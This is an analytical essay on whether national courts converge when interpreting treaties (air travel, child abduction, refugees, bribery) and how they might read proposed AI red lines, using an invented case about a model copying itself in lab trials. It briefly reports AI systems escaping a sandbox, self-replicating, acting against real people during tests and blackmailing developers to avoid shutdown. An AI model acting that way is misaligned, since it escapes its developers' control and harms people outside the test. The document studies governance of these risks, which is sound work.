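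The treaty does not define where a child "habitually" lives, and courts have moved closer together on that too. Some used to give most weight to what the parents intended, while others looked at how far the child had settled. The EU's court adopted a broad factual test around 2010 in cases on an EU custody regulation. The UK Supreme Court followed it in 2013, and Canada's Supreme Court adopted a similar approach in 2018, partly to align Canada with other countries. In *Monasky v. Taglieri* (2020), about a baby whose mother took her from Italy to Ohio at eight weeks old, the US Supreme Court also decided to consider all the circumstances, and cited those foreign courts.

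Of the four treaties, this is probably the clearest example of courts giving up their own approach for a shared one. But judges who share the test can still weigh the facts differently, as with the safety rules under the Sales Convention.

Courts agree less about the exception for grave risk. Under an EU regulation that has applied since 2022, a court may not refuse a return on this ground alone if there are adequate arrangements to protect the child afterwards. In *Golan v. Saada* (2022), the US Supreme Court held that American judges do not have to consider such arrangements once they find a grave risk. A mother who fled violence could therefore keep her child in New York on facts that would oblige a court in Paris to order a return. The EU rule applies only to abductions between EU member states, so the two courts would apply different legislation as well as the same treaty article.

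### Refugees and the "one true meaning"

The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people outside their own country who have a well-founded fear of persecution because of their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or "membership of a particular social group". A state may not send such a person back to that danger. A state can take another to the International Court of Justice over what the treaty means, but none has done so.

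National judges get some guidance from the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, which supervises the Refugee Convention and publishes a handbook and guidelines that do not bind courts. UNHCR's Refworld site also collects national rulings, and refugee law judges have had their own international association since 1997. EU members share a directive that defines who qualifies for protection, and the EU Court of Justice interprets it.

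In the 1990s states disagreed about whether people who fled militias or other armed groups, rather than a government, could be refugees. Courts in Canada, Britain and several other countries held that they could be if their own state was unable to protect them. Germany and France generally required that the state had carried out the persecution, or at least encouraged or tolerated it. This excluded many people from countries with no working government.

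The House of Lords dealt with the disagreement in *Adan and Aitseguer* in December 2000. Lul Adan had fled Somalia and been refused asylum in Germany. Hamid Aitseguer feared an armed Islamist group in Algeria and had traveled through France. The British government wanted to return Adan to Germany and Aitseguer to France. Under a British statute it could do so only if those countries would not send them on to a third country in breach of the Refugee Convention. The government argued that the treaty allowed a range of reasonable readings and that the German and French readings fell within that range.

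The law lords rejected this unanimously. Lord Steyn wrote that a court must look for the treaty's international meaning, free of its own legal culture, and that "there can only be one true meaning". This is an unusually strong statement of autonomous interpretation. On that view, the German and French readings were wrong, even if the courts there held them sincerely, and the two removals could not go ahead. A British court cannot overrule a German one, but it could stop the British government from acting on the German reading.

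A judge cannot tell from the principle which reading is the true one. The law lords pointed to the treaty's purpose, UNHCR's handbook and the practice of most other states. These are good reasons, but a German judge could have accepted that there is one true meaning and still maintained that Germany's reading was correct.

The ruling also had less practical effect than its language suggests. Parliament had already required the authorities in 1999 to treat EU members as safe for this purpose, so later applicants could not use the same argument. Germany and France changed their position through legislation, at about the time EU governments agreed on the directive, which recognizes persecution by non-state groups. France's law took effect in 2004 and Germany's in 2005. In Switzerland, which is outside the EU, the asylum appeals commission made the same change in a 2006 ruling. The *Adan* judgment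 may have influenced the negotiators, but foreign case law alone had not persuaded the German courts to change their position.

Courts have disagreed for longer over "particular social group," a phrase that Sweden proposed late in the drafting of the treaty and that the delegates hardly discussed. American immigration judges held in *Matter of Acosta* (1985) that members of such a group must share a characteristic that they cannot, or should not have to, change. Canada's Supreme Court built on that ruling in *Ward* (1993). In a 1997 case about a couple who feared sterilization under China's one-child policy, Australia's High Court put more weight on whether society sees the people as a group.

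UNHCR tried to reconcile the two approaches in 2002 with guidelines that accept a group if its members share a characteristic *or* if society perceives them as a group. The EU directive joined the two conditions with "and", so on its ordinary wording a group must meet both. American immigration judges also began to require more than an unchangeable characteristic, and by 2014 they required the group to have clear boundaries and be socially distinct. In Britain, a tribunal held in 2020 that either condition was enough, but Parliament reversed this in 2022 by requiring both.

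Different readings of "particular social group" can decide whether a woman who flees domestic violence gets asylum. In January 2024 the EU's court held that women as a whole in a country can be such a group if they face violence there because of their sex. In July 2025 the US Board of Immigration Appeals held in *Matter of K-E-S-G-* that a group defined only by sex, or by sex and nationality, is too broad. A woman who flees El Salvador can therefore rely on being a Salvadoran woman if she applies in Madrid, but in Houston she has to find a narrower group, and American judges have rejected many of those too.

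Leading judgments on social groups cite foreign courts freely. *Ward* discussed *Acosta*, and the Australian and British courts then discussed *Ward*. Foreign rulings appear less often in ordinary asylum decisions. *The Limits of Transnational Law* (2010), a collection edited by Guy Goodwin-Gill and Hélène Lambert, examined practice in several EU countries and found that judges rarely used asylum rulings from one another's countries, with British courts a partial exception. The study predates most of the EU court's case law on refugees, which now gives those judges a common source. But most asylum appeals depend on whether the judge believes the applicant and on conditions in one country, and a foreign ruling about another applicant seldom helps with either.

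### Bribery and criminal statutes

The OECD's 1997 Anti-Bribery Convention requires each member to make it a crime to bribe a foreign public official to win business or some other improper advantage. It had 46 parties by 2024. It differs from the other three treaties because courts do not usually apply its text. Each state writes the offence into its own criminal law and prosecutes it in its own courts.

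The official commentaries, which the negotiating governments adopted along with the treaty, call for "functional equivalence" between national measures rather than identical laws. States may choose their own wording and go further than the minimum. American law, for example, exempts small payments that speed up routine tasks, such as stamping a customs form. British law has no such exemption, and Canada abolished its own in 2017. The same $50 payment to a customs clerk can therefore be a crime for a British exporter but not for an American one, without either country breaking the treaty.

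Criminal courts have a strong reason to keep to the wording of their own statute, because people should be able to find out in advance what the law punishes. A ruling from another country on a differently worded law doesn't give them fair warning. The French criminal code requires judges to interpret criminal law strictly. Germany's constitution bars judges from using analogy to extend an offence beyond its wording. Under the rule of lenity, American courts resolve serious doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor.

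These principles restrict prosecutors' use of foreign rulings more than defendants'. A defendant can cite a lenient foreign decision to support a narrow reading, but a prosecutor can use a severe one only to choose among meanings that the wording of the domestic law already allows. If courts borrowed from each other under these conditions, they would be more likely to converge on a narrow offence than a broad one.

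Foreign rulings are also scarce. An OECD study, *Resolving Foreign Bribery Cases with Non-Trial Resolutions* (2019), found that about four in five concluded cases had ended without a trial, mostly through settlements with companies. A settlement may describe the facts in detail, but it doesn't include a judge's ruling on a disputed reading of the law. Many parties to the treaty have never concluded a case.

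Courts in different countries have nonetheless dealt with the question of whether an employee of a state-owned company is a public official. In 2008 Germany's Bundesgerichtshof considered payments of about €6 million by Siemens managers to managers at Enel, an Italian power company in which the state still held a large share. It held that "foreign official" in the German statute takes its meaning from the OECD treaty, not from Italian or German administrative law. It also accepted that the Enel managers were not officials.

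In *United States v. Esquenazi* (2014), an American appeals court had to decide whether employees of Haiti's state telephone company counted as foreign officials. Two Florida telecoms executives had bribed them. The American statute covers officials of a foreign government's "instrumentality" but does not define the word. The court read it to mean an entity that the government controls and that performs a function the government treats as its own. It held that the employees qualified and upheld one executive's 15-year sentence.

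These results are probably compatible, although they look different. According to the treaty's commentaries, employees of a public company perform a public function unless the company operates on a normal commercial basis, without subsidies or other privileges. Enel was competing in an open market by then, whereas the Haitian company had enjoyed a monopoly. Both courts used the treaty to interpret their own statutes, and the American judges could do so because Congress had amended the statute in 1998 to comply with it. The commentaries gave both courts a common reference, even if neither had read the other's judgments. The drafters of the Sales Convention left judges no such official commentary.

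States review how other members apply the bribery convention through the OECD Working Group on Bribery. Officials from two member countries visit a third, question its prosecutors and judges, and draft a report that the whole group adopts. The country under review can comment on the report but cannot block it, and the OECD publishes it. The first round of reviews covered the wording of each country's statute, and later rounds have covered how well the country enforces it.

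Britain's experience shows how the reviews and the courts can differ. In 2006 the Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into arms sales by BAE Systems to Saudi Arabia, after Saudi officials threatened to stop cooperating against terrorism. Article 5 of the treaty forbids prosecutors to let relations with another state influence them. In the *Corner House* case (2008), the House of Lords held that the decision to stop was lawful, but it did not settle whether Article 5 lets prosecutors consider national security. Some law lords doubted that a national court should settle that question, since the parties had created the Working Group to supervise the treaty and had not given that role to any court.

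The Working Group sharply criticized Britain later that year for dropping the case and for its outdated bribery law. Parliament passed a new Bribery Act in 2010. The criticism contributed more to this change than the litigation had, though British reformers had also wanted a new law for years.

Neither reviewers nor judges can make a government prosecute. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in new investigations under the American foreign bribery statute, arguing that it put American companies at a disadvantage. The Justice Department resumed enforcement in June under narrower priorities. The statute's wording and the case law on it stayed the same, but for a few months American exporters had much less reason to fear prosecution.

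### How the four treaties compare

| Treaty | What the state has at stake | Number of cases | Main tools for uniformity | Specialist judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air travel | Little, as the claims are private | Unknown, as many settle | Foreign rulings; the EU's court for its members | Few |
| Child abduction | Some, as each state wants its own children returned | More than 2,000 requests a year | INCADAT, judges' network, guides, review meetings | In many countries |
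| Refugees | A great deal, as the government is a party to each case | Hundreds of thousands of decisions a year | UNHCR guidelines, judges' association; the EU's court for its members | In many countries |
| Bribery | A great deal, as the defendants are often its own exporters | Few, and most end without a trial | Official commentaries, peer review | Few, though some countries have specialist prosecutors |

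Courts have agreed most on child abduction and, outside the EU, on air travel. That fits the idea that they converge more easily when their governments have less to lose. Reciprocity probably helps too. A country that refuses to return abducted children can expect less help when a parent abducts a child from that country. But a country that reads "refugee" narrowly loses nothing when others read it broadly, and may even receive fewer applicants.

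Shared tools and specialist judges explain less of the agreement between national courts than one might expect. English, Australian and American courts reached similar results on thrombosis claims against airlines without a database, a judges' network or a uniform interpretation clause. But they had a short American definition of "accident" to start from, and they share a language, which Siems found to be the strongest influence on which European courts cite each other. Refugee law has specialist judges, UN guidelines and an international association, yet its courts still disagree about whether women can be a social group. The judges' network may have contributed to agreement on child abduction, but no one can separate its effect from that of reciprocity.

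Having many cases does not bring agreement either. Asylum tribunals decide far more cases than courts applying the other treaties, but this mostly gives each country its own precedents to cite, as happened with the Sales Convention in Germany and the United States. Bribery law has too few cases, so a disputed word can go for years without any court interpreting it.

Governments have also intervened more directly where they had more at stake. Britain's Parliament limited the effect of *Adan* before the House of Lords had decided it, and later required both conditions of a test where a tribunal had required only one. But new statutes also brought Germany and France into line with other countries on persecution by armed groups, and gave Britain a modern bribery law. On these questions, the legislature decided whether to adopt a foreign reading. It has no duty to follow one, and it can change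 the law for every court in the country at once.

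## AI red lines that national courts might be asked to apply

As of early December 2026, no treaty bans a specific AI behavior or use worldwide. Campaigners and UN officials have called for such bans, some governments and companies have made voluntary promises, and researchers have drafted an agreement that no government has adopted. A judge hearing an AI case can apply only prohibitions in national law or, in the EU, EU law.

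### Calls, promises and one convention

The Global Call for AI Red Lines has more than 300 prominent supporters, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) lists six domains on which the campaign reports agreement in its workshops: mass manipulation, children's safety, loss of control over AI systems, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and lethal autonomous weapons. These are still subjects for negotiation rather than rules. A judge could not tell from the words "mass manipulation" whether a ban would cover a chatbot that steers voters toward one candidate.

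The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes a London meeting of more than 140 officials, executives, campaigners and academics in December 2025. Participants favored red lines in seven domains, adding AI control of critical infrastructure, and human rights and justice. The campaign wanted governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, but no agreement is in sight.

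On 7 September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, asked the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains to agree on red lines. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called AI "too powerful" if it "escapes its testing environment" or blackmails its developers to avoid shutdown. This wording is closer to a rule, but a court would still have to decide what counts as an escape. In July, OpenAI confirmed that one of its models broke out of a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and reached the AI platform Hugging Face. In another case, a developer's lawyer could argue that a model did not escape if it used a connection that engineers had left open by mistake.

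On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Two weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

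The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the EU, produced the first binding treaty on AI. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories when Albania signed in June 2026. According to Eunews, the treaty takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 but is not a member state, so its ratification counts toward the five but not the three. The Dutch government's Treaty Database gives no date of entry into force for the EU (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*), so the treaty was apparently not yet in force in mid-2026.

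The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence does not list banned uses. Article 16 requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. One country could therefore ban live facial recognition in public places while its neighbor allows it, and both could be complying with the convention. National defense is outside the convention's scope.

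No court interprets the convention for all its parties. States must settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and a conference of the parties can recommend how to interpret the text. The EU's Court of Justice will presumably interpret it for EU members, as it does with the Montreal Convention on air travel.

### What twenty jurisdictions already prohibit

If many countries already had similar bans, a treaty could borrow their wording and judges would have some experience to build on. To test this, Schwab and colleagues examined the rules on general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models, including Brazil, the EU, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. They found 127 prohibitions as of 30 July 2026, of which 90 ban a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 a harmful outcome.

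Courts cannot enforce many of these prohibitions because they are in guidelines, strategies or bills that have not passed. About half of the bans on uses are binding law, but only about a fifth of the bans on capabilities are, which makes roughly 45 binding bans on uses and five on capabilities across all 20 jurisdictions. The United Arab Emirates, Australia and India account for 19 of the 24 capability bans, and Schwab and colleagues note that these countries mostly write "should" instead of "shall not". None of the 127 prohibitions sets a level of capability at which it takes effect.

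The international debate is largely about capabilities. A ban on using AI to give citizens a social score requires a judge to decide what somebody did, which courts do routinely, but a ban on systems "capable of" designing a pathogen requires a judge to decide what a system could do if somebody asked. The answer depends on who tests the system, with what tools and for how long, and the words "capable of" do not specify which test counts. For example, a model might refuse every direct request but comply after a user disguises the question or someone retrains it to remove its safeguards.

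Only 43 percent of the prohibitions fall within the Global Call's six domains. One concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive hacking. Many of the binding bans fall outside those domains, including eight in the EU's AI Act, such as those on scraping facial images and on inferring political opinions from biometric data.

Even where jurisdictions address the same risk, their wording differs. On loss of control, Emirati ethics principles rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people. An assessment framework in New South Wales requires limits on self-replication and a real-time kill switch. Indian guidelines call for human approval of critical autonomous actions, and an EU code of practice commits developers not to proceed in certain circumstances. A system that copied itself to another server without hurting or deceiving anyone might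 breach the New South Wales limit but not the Emirati one.

Schwab and colleagues left out the United States, China, defense and all case law. Their results therefore show how little wording the countries they covered share, but not how judges have interpreted it.

### Words a judge would have to interpret

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, has published one of the most detailed drafts of an AI red line. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that states ban the development of AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No court could safely test whether a system meets that definition, so the draft relies mainly on limits on training computation. It bans training runs of more than 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and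 further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. Runs above 10^22 FLOP need approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

The drafters would have preferred to limit capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before it is trained. They also argue that numerical caps prevent disputes about qualitative language, and cite a 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Numbers do help, but somebody still has to decide what to count. Suppose a company successively retrains an existing model fifteen times, using 9 × 10^21 FLOP each time, for a total of 1.35 × 10^23. The company has broken the ban if this counts as one training run, but did not even need approval if it counts as fifteen. The draft defines a training run as a process that optimizes an AI's parameters, but does not specify when one run ends and the next begins.

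The draft also restricts research that "would materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), including methods that would "dramatically reduce" the computing power needed to develop such systems. A judge would have to decide whether, for example, a 15 percent reduction is dramatic. An international technical body would answer researchers' questions about which research is restricted, and could change the restrictions. In an emergency, its director-general could immediately change the computing thresholds or the list of restricted research for up to 30 days. A national court might refuse to convict a researcher for work that an order had made illegal only a week earlier, if the country's legislature had never seen the order.

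"Deploy" is a more ordinary word, but legal texts differ in how they treat it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, and excludes access that is mainly for developing or evaluating it. The EU's AI Act instead separates placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, and a company can put a system into service for its own use. The draft agreement bans deploying superintelligence but does not define "deploy". A company that kept a model in-house and let it run the company's research would not have deployed it under California's definition, and a judge applying the draft would have to decide whether to read the word that way.

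SB 53 is a disclosure law rather than a ban, but its definition of "catastrophic risk" contains the kind of threshold that a red line might use. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of several listed ways, such as evading its developer's control or committing a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A court can easily apply the casualty threshold after an incident, but if a regulator acts earlier, the court has to decide how likely a disaster must be before the risk is "material".

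Courts already have some experience judging human oversight. EU data protection law restricts important decisions about people that rest "solely" on automated processing. Several Uber drivers in Britain and one in Portugal sued in Amsterdam, where Uber's European company is based, arguing that software had dismissed them for fraud. A court there accepted in 2021 that Uber's staff had made the decisions. In 2023 the appeal court applied the same law and reached the opposite result for most of the drivers, because Uber had not shown that its staff's role was much more than a formality. Diplomats who discuss autonomous weapons often call for "meaningful human control", which would raise a similar question about whether a soldier who has a few seconds to approve a target is really making the decision.

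### How a red line could reach a court

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that scholars expect states to respond to a breach with sanctions, an appeal to the UN Security Council, or shared technical control over one another's AI infrastructure. Scher and colleagues would send disputes between states to an Executive Council that acts by consensus and initially consists of the United States and China, so either country could presumably block a finding against itself. But their draft also requires each state to pass laws that penalize banned research, and national courts would normally hear the resulting cases.

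An AI system cannot be a defendant, so a criminal statute has to turn a red line on AI behavior into a duty on a person or company. If a treaty bans AI systems from copying themselves without human approval, each legislature has to decide who commits the crime and whether it requires intent or only carelessness. Without such a statute, prosecutors in most countries could not bring a charge.

Even when a statute makes breaking a treaty's ban a crime, a national court may read the statute narrowly for domestic reasons, as happened in *Bond v. United States* (2014). The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of toxic chemicals except for permitted purposes, and an American statute makes breaking that ban a crime. Carol Anne Bond spread two toxic chemicals on the car, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. The US Supreme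 Court overturned Bond's conviction under the statute. Six justices held that Congress had not clearly meant to take over local crimes that the states normally punish, while the other three thought the statute's wording plainly covered what she did. The majority may have reached a sensible result, but its main reason was the American division of power between the federal government and the states, which would not apply in a French court.

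The draft agreement would create another difficulty in criminal cases because it presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without authorization aims to create superintelligence. States can accept this presumption between themselves, but a criminal court would usually require the prosecutor to prove the defendant's intent.

Red lines would probably reach court more often when a company appeals a regulator's fine and asks the court to decide what the rule means. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), American judges have had to decide for themselves what a federal statute means, whereas Canadian judges often accept a regulator's reading if it is reasonable, unless the legislature has provided a right of appeal. So in some cases the regulator would in effect settle the meaning of a red line in Canada, while a judge would settle it in the United States.

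This route requires a regulator that can detect and punish breaches. Schwab and colleagues found that 56 percent of the 127 prohibitions do not specify how to detect a breach. Of the 11 jurisdictions with a body that evaluates AI models, only the EU has one that can act on its findings.

Governments can usually ask a court for an injunction, which could stop a training run or a release before anyone is hurt. In 1979 the US government persuaded a court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the law on nuclear secrets violated freedom of speech. A ban on publishing AI research would raise the same question about free speech.

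Private citizens would find it much harder to get an injunction because they need standing, a sufficient personal stake in the case. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and journalists lacked standing to challenge a secret surveillance program. They could not show that harm to them was "certainly impending", partly because the government did not disclose whom it was watching. Someone suing over a secret AI project would face the same problem.

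People who have already suffered harm have standing to claim damages, and they may argue that a developer who crossed a red line was negligent. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, predicts that developers will reply that nobody could have foreseen exactly how an autonomous system caused the injury. The article rejects that defense because it would reward companies for building systems they do not understand. A red line could help the victim here, because a government that bans a behavior has evidently foreseen it. But the victim must first identify the AI that did the damage, a problem that *How to Count AIs* addresses. An agent may consist of many copies running on several companies' models, and each company can blame another.

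Citizens can also sue a government for failing to act. In the *Urgenda* case (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court relied on the European Convention on Human Rights to order the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25 percent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. A month later, an American appeals court dismissed a similar climate case by 21 young people, *Juliana v. United States*, because it thought judges had no power to order the remedy the plaintiffs wanted. Dutch courts might likewise hear a claim that a government had failed to enforce an AI red line, while American courts might not. The *Corner House* case on arms sales to Saudi Arabia suggests that English judges would hear such a claim but give the government considerable freedom on national security.

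Secrecy and immunity are the main obstacles in military cases. The US government can ask a judge to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets, and judges have dismissed lawsuits that could not continue without it. A foreign state is generally immune from claims about what its armed forces do in war, as the International Court of Justice confirmed in a 2012 ruling between Germany and Italy. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, and California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Of the Global Call's six domains, lethal autonomous weapons are therefore probably the least likely to come before an ordinary judge.

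### The EU's court above the national courts

The EU is the main place where national courts can refer questions about AI red lines to a common court. Article 5 of its AI Act has banned certain practices since February 2025. One is using manipulative techniques that materially distort people's behavior and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm". Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities enforce the bans, and companies can appeal to national courts. A judge in Madrid who is unsure what "significant harm" means can ask the Court of Justice, and a court of last resort generally must ask. The answer then binds courts in all 27 member states.

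A German case about credit scores shows how this works. Schufa, a credit agency, calculates the probability that people will repay their debts. It argued that only the banks that bought its scores made decisions about people. An administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether the score was itself an automated decision under EU data protection law. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that it was, if the bank relied heavily on it. Courts in other member states, such as the Netherlands and Spain, can no longer adopt Schufa's argument.

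Neither the Court of Justice nor any national court in the EU seems to have published a ruling yet on what an Article 5 ban means. When a national court asks the Court of Justice, the answer may take a while. The Wiesbaden court waited more than two years in the Schufa case.

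## Whether national readings of an AI red line would converge

No international AI red line is in force, so no court has interpreted one. A hypothetical case can show where judges might disagree, and the record under other treaties gives some idea of whether the disagreement would last.

### An invented case: four copies in a hundred trials

In a hypothetical case, a treaty bans deploying an AI system "capable of copying itself to outside computers without authorization". A developer offers the same model in three countries that have joined the treaty. A laboratory instructed the model 100 times to copy itself onto a machine for which it had no password, and the model succeeded four times. As far as anyone knows, it has never done so in use. Each country's regulator orders the developer to withdraw the model, and the developer appeals to the national court.

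Court A holds that a system is capable of anything it has done, even once, and upholds the order. Court B holds that a system is capable of something only if it is likely to succeed. It lets the model stay on sale because 96 of the 100 attempts failed. Court C requires evidence that the deployed model has copied itself. There is none, so the model stays on sale there too.

Court A's reading suits a ban meant to apply before anyone is hurt, but it makes a model's legality depend on how many trials the testers run. If the model's true success rate is 4 percent, a laboratory that stopped after 20 trials would have a 44 percent chance of seeing no copy (0.96^20 = 0.44), in which case the model would be legal. A laboratory that ran enough trials could get almost any advanced model banned.

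Court B avoids that result, but whether success is "likely" also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 4 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success passes one half at the seventeenth attempt (1 − 0.96^17 = 0.5004). A judge who considers a single attempt would clear the model, while one who considers a year of use might not. The developer would answer that the testers told the model to copy itself and that ordinary users don't, so the number of attempts in use may be close to zero.

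Court C's reading fits the text least well, because the text bans deploying a capable system whether or not the system has used its capability. A judge might still prefer it if the penalty is severe, because developers would then be punished only for something that has happened. But the line between the laboratory and use is less clear than this reading requires. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents with open internet access had acted against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs of one of its cybersecurity tests, according to its *Incident Report*. If a model copied itself onto a stranger's server during such a test, court C would have to decide whether that counts as deployment.

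The disagreement changes with the facts. The table assumes that court B considers one attempt at a time.

| Copies in 100 trials | Copies in use | Court A | Court B | Court C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Legal | Legal | Legal |
| 4 | 0 | Banned | Legal | Legal |
| 80 | 0 | Banned | Banned | Legal |
| 4 | 1 | Banned | Legal | Banned |

In the last row, court B allows a model that has already escaped once. Its judges would probably change their test when such a case arrived, but they might not adopt court A's.

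The rest of the treaty's sentence could also divide the courts. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication, counts both a copy on the same computer and a copy on a neighboring machine, although it treats the second as much more relevant to risk. Only the second could be a copy to an "outside" computer, and a judge might also require that the computer belong to someone else. In some of the tests in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the model installed a copy of a different model, so it arguably did not copy "itself". The developer could also argue that all four copies were authorized, since the laboratory had set the task.

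### What courts B and C would do with the first ruling

Suppose court A rules first and the treaty has a clause like Article 7 of the Sales Convention. Courts B and C must then consider the ruling but do not have to follow it, and they must ignore any special meaning that "capable" has in their own law. All three readings would still be possible, because a judge could reach each one without using national law, as with the three possible meanings of "place of business" under the Sales Convention.

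Court B would probably accept part of court A's reasoning. It could agree that the ban applies before any harm occurs but object that court A had not considered how often a system must succeed. It might then lower its standard from a 50 percent chance of success to 25 percent. The model succeeds 4 percent of the time, so it would still pass, and court B's result would stay the same even though its standard had moved much closer to court A's.

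Court C has no such middle position, because it must either require conduct in use or not. After Court A's ruling, it would at least have to address the wording, since drafters who wanted to ban only actual copying could have written "a system that copies itself". A judge who took the clause seriously would need to answer this argument, and might find an answer in a national criminal statute that differs from the treaty.

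Court C could also accept court A's reading of "capable" and decide for the developer on a narrower ground, for example that the laboratory had not reported the four copies when the developer released the model. Later courts would then find only one reading of "capable" in the two judgments. Justice Scalia suggested a similar course in the case of the asthmatic airline passenger.

The clause would therefore most likely lead courts B and C to give better reasons and leave the model legal in both countries. This is an inference, but it fits how the Ontario judge treated the American ruling in the cork case.

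The order of the rulings could matter more than the wording of the clause. If court C had ruled first and court B had agreed with it, court A would have faced two foreign rulings in the developer's favor. In the simple model of courts that follow one another, once one reading leads by two rulings, every later court adopts it, whether or not it is right.

### Conditions that favor agreement

Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models and offer them in many countries, so courts in several countries could judge the same model. That hardly ever happens with a shipment of goods. A regulator that had won in country A would have good reason to send the judgment to its counterpart in country B, since both face the same developer. Air travel gives this argument modest support, because international airlines face similar claims in many countries and courts outside the EU mostly agree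 on what an "accident" is.

But the developer would be the only party present in every case, so its lawyers would know all the rulings and cite the helpful ones. Barristers in common-law countries must disclose a binding ruling that hurts their client, but a foreign ruling is not binding, so this duty would not cover it. A well-informed regulator could cite the rulings the developer left out, but a small one with few lawyers might not.

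Courts could also rely on the same technical evidence. This made no difference in the invented case, because all three courts accepted the evidence of the four copies and disagreed only about the word "capable". Real evidence would be less clear. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan et al., 2025) reported that AI systems had already passed the self-replication red line, although existing evaluations had not found this.

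*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025, none of which scored highly on whether its results would carry over to real deployment. Only two tested autonomous replication. One provided weak evidence that the systems could do it and the other weak evidence that they could not, so the review called the evidence "speculative". In a court case at that time about whether a system could replicate autonomously, the lawyers on each side could have cited a respectable study.

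A shared test would do more than shared results to help national courts converge. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, better instructions and tools raised a leading model's score on a set of cybersecurity tasks by nearly 10 percentage points without changing the model. Two laboratories that tested the invented model with different tools could easily report 4 percent and 14 percent. If the treaty specified the tools and the number of attempts, every court would start from the same figure.

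Bribery law suggests that a common reference can help national courts agree. The official commentaries to the OECD treaty helped German and American courts reach compatible results on who counts as a foreign official. Those courts did not have to measure a technical ability, however. For an AI red line that depends on one, governments would first need a test they could agree on. *SOCK*, which appeared in September 2025, identified no existing standard test that covered self-replication from start to finish.

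Translation is the condition that has improved most. Courts B and C could read court A's full judgment in their own languages within minutes. Language strongly shaped citations in Siems's European data, so easier translation should lead judges to consult a wider range of courts, although this is an inference. Translation alone would not be enough, since the homeward trend is strong even among English-speaking judges with plenty of foreign rulings available in English.

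### Conditions that favor drift

Red-line cases would probably be rare, since few companies could break the rules and most would rather negotiate with a regulator than go to trial. Years could pass without a ruling on a disputed word, as in bribery law. But if each country had only one or two red-line cases, its judges would have to look abroad, as Norway's did under the Sales Convention, so the shortage of cases may delay agreement more than prevent it.

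Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. A developer would want to protect its trade secrets, and no government would want a judgment to explain how to make a model break into other computers. Court B might learn that court A had found "sufficient capability" without learning that this meant four copies in 100 trials. The Louisiana judgment on mammography machines has the same defect because it omits the arbitrators' reasons. A careful judge could reduce this problem by publishing the legal test and withholding only the technical details.

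Even the experts who advise the judge may not know enough. Schwab and colleagues cite reports from independent evaluators that developers give them inconsistent access to unreleased models, for days rather than weeks. Uuk and colleagues write that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically without acting irresponsibly. Courts would therefore have the weakest evidence in the most important cases, and judges could rely more on their own assumptions.

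Judges also tend to accept their government's view on national security. If the government of country A calls the model a threat and the government of country C calls it essential to defense, judges who defer to them will reach opposite results even if they agree on what the treaty means. If the governments had already agreed on a reading, deference would make the rulings converge. Refugee and bribery law suggest that such agreement is hardest to reach where governments have the most at stake, as they would with advanced AI.

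It is less clear that judges would protect their own country's companies. In the bribery examples, prosecutors and a president, not judges, held back enforcement. Most countries also have no leading AI developer to protect. The greater danger is probably that a government with such a developer would never enforce the ban against it. Foreign judges would then have no ruling from the country where the evidence and expertise are.

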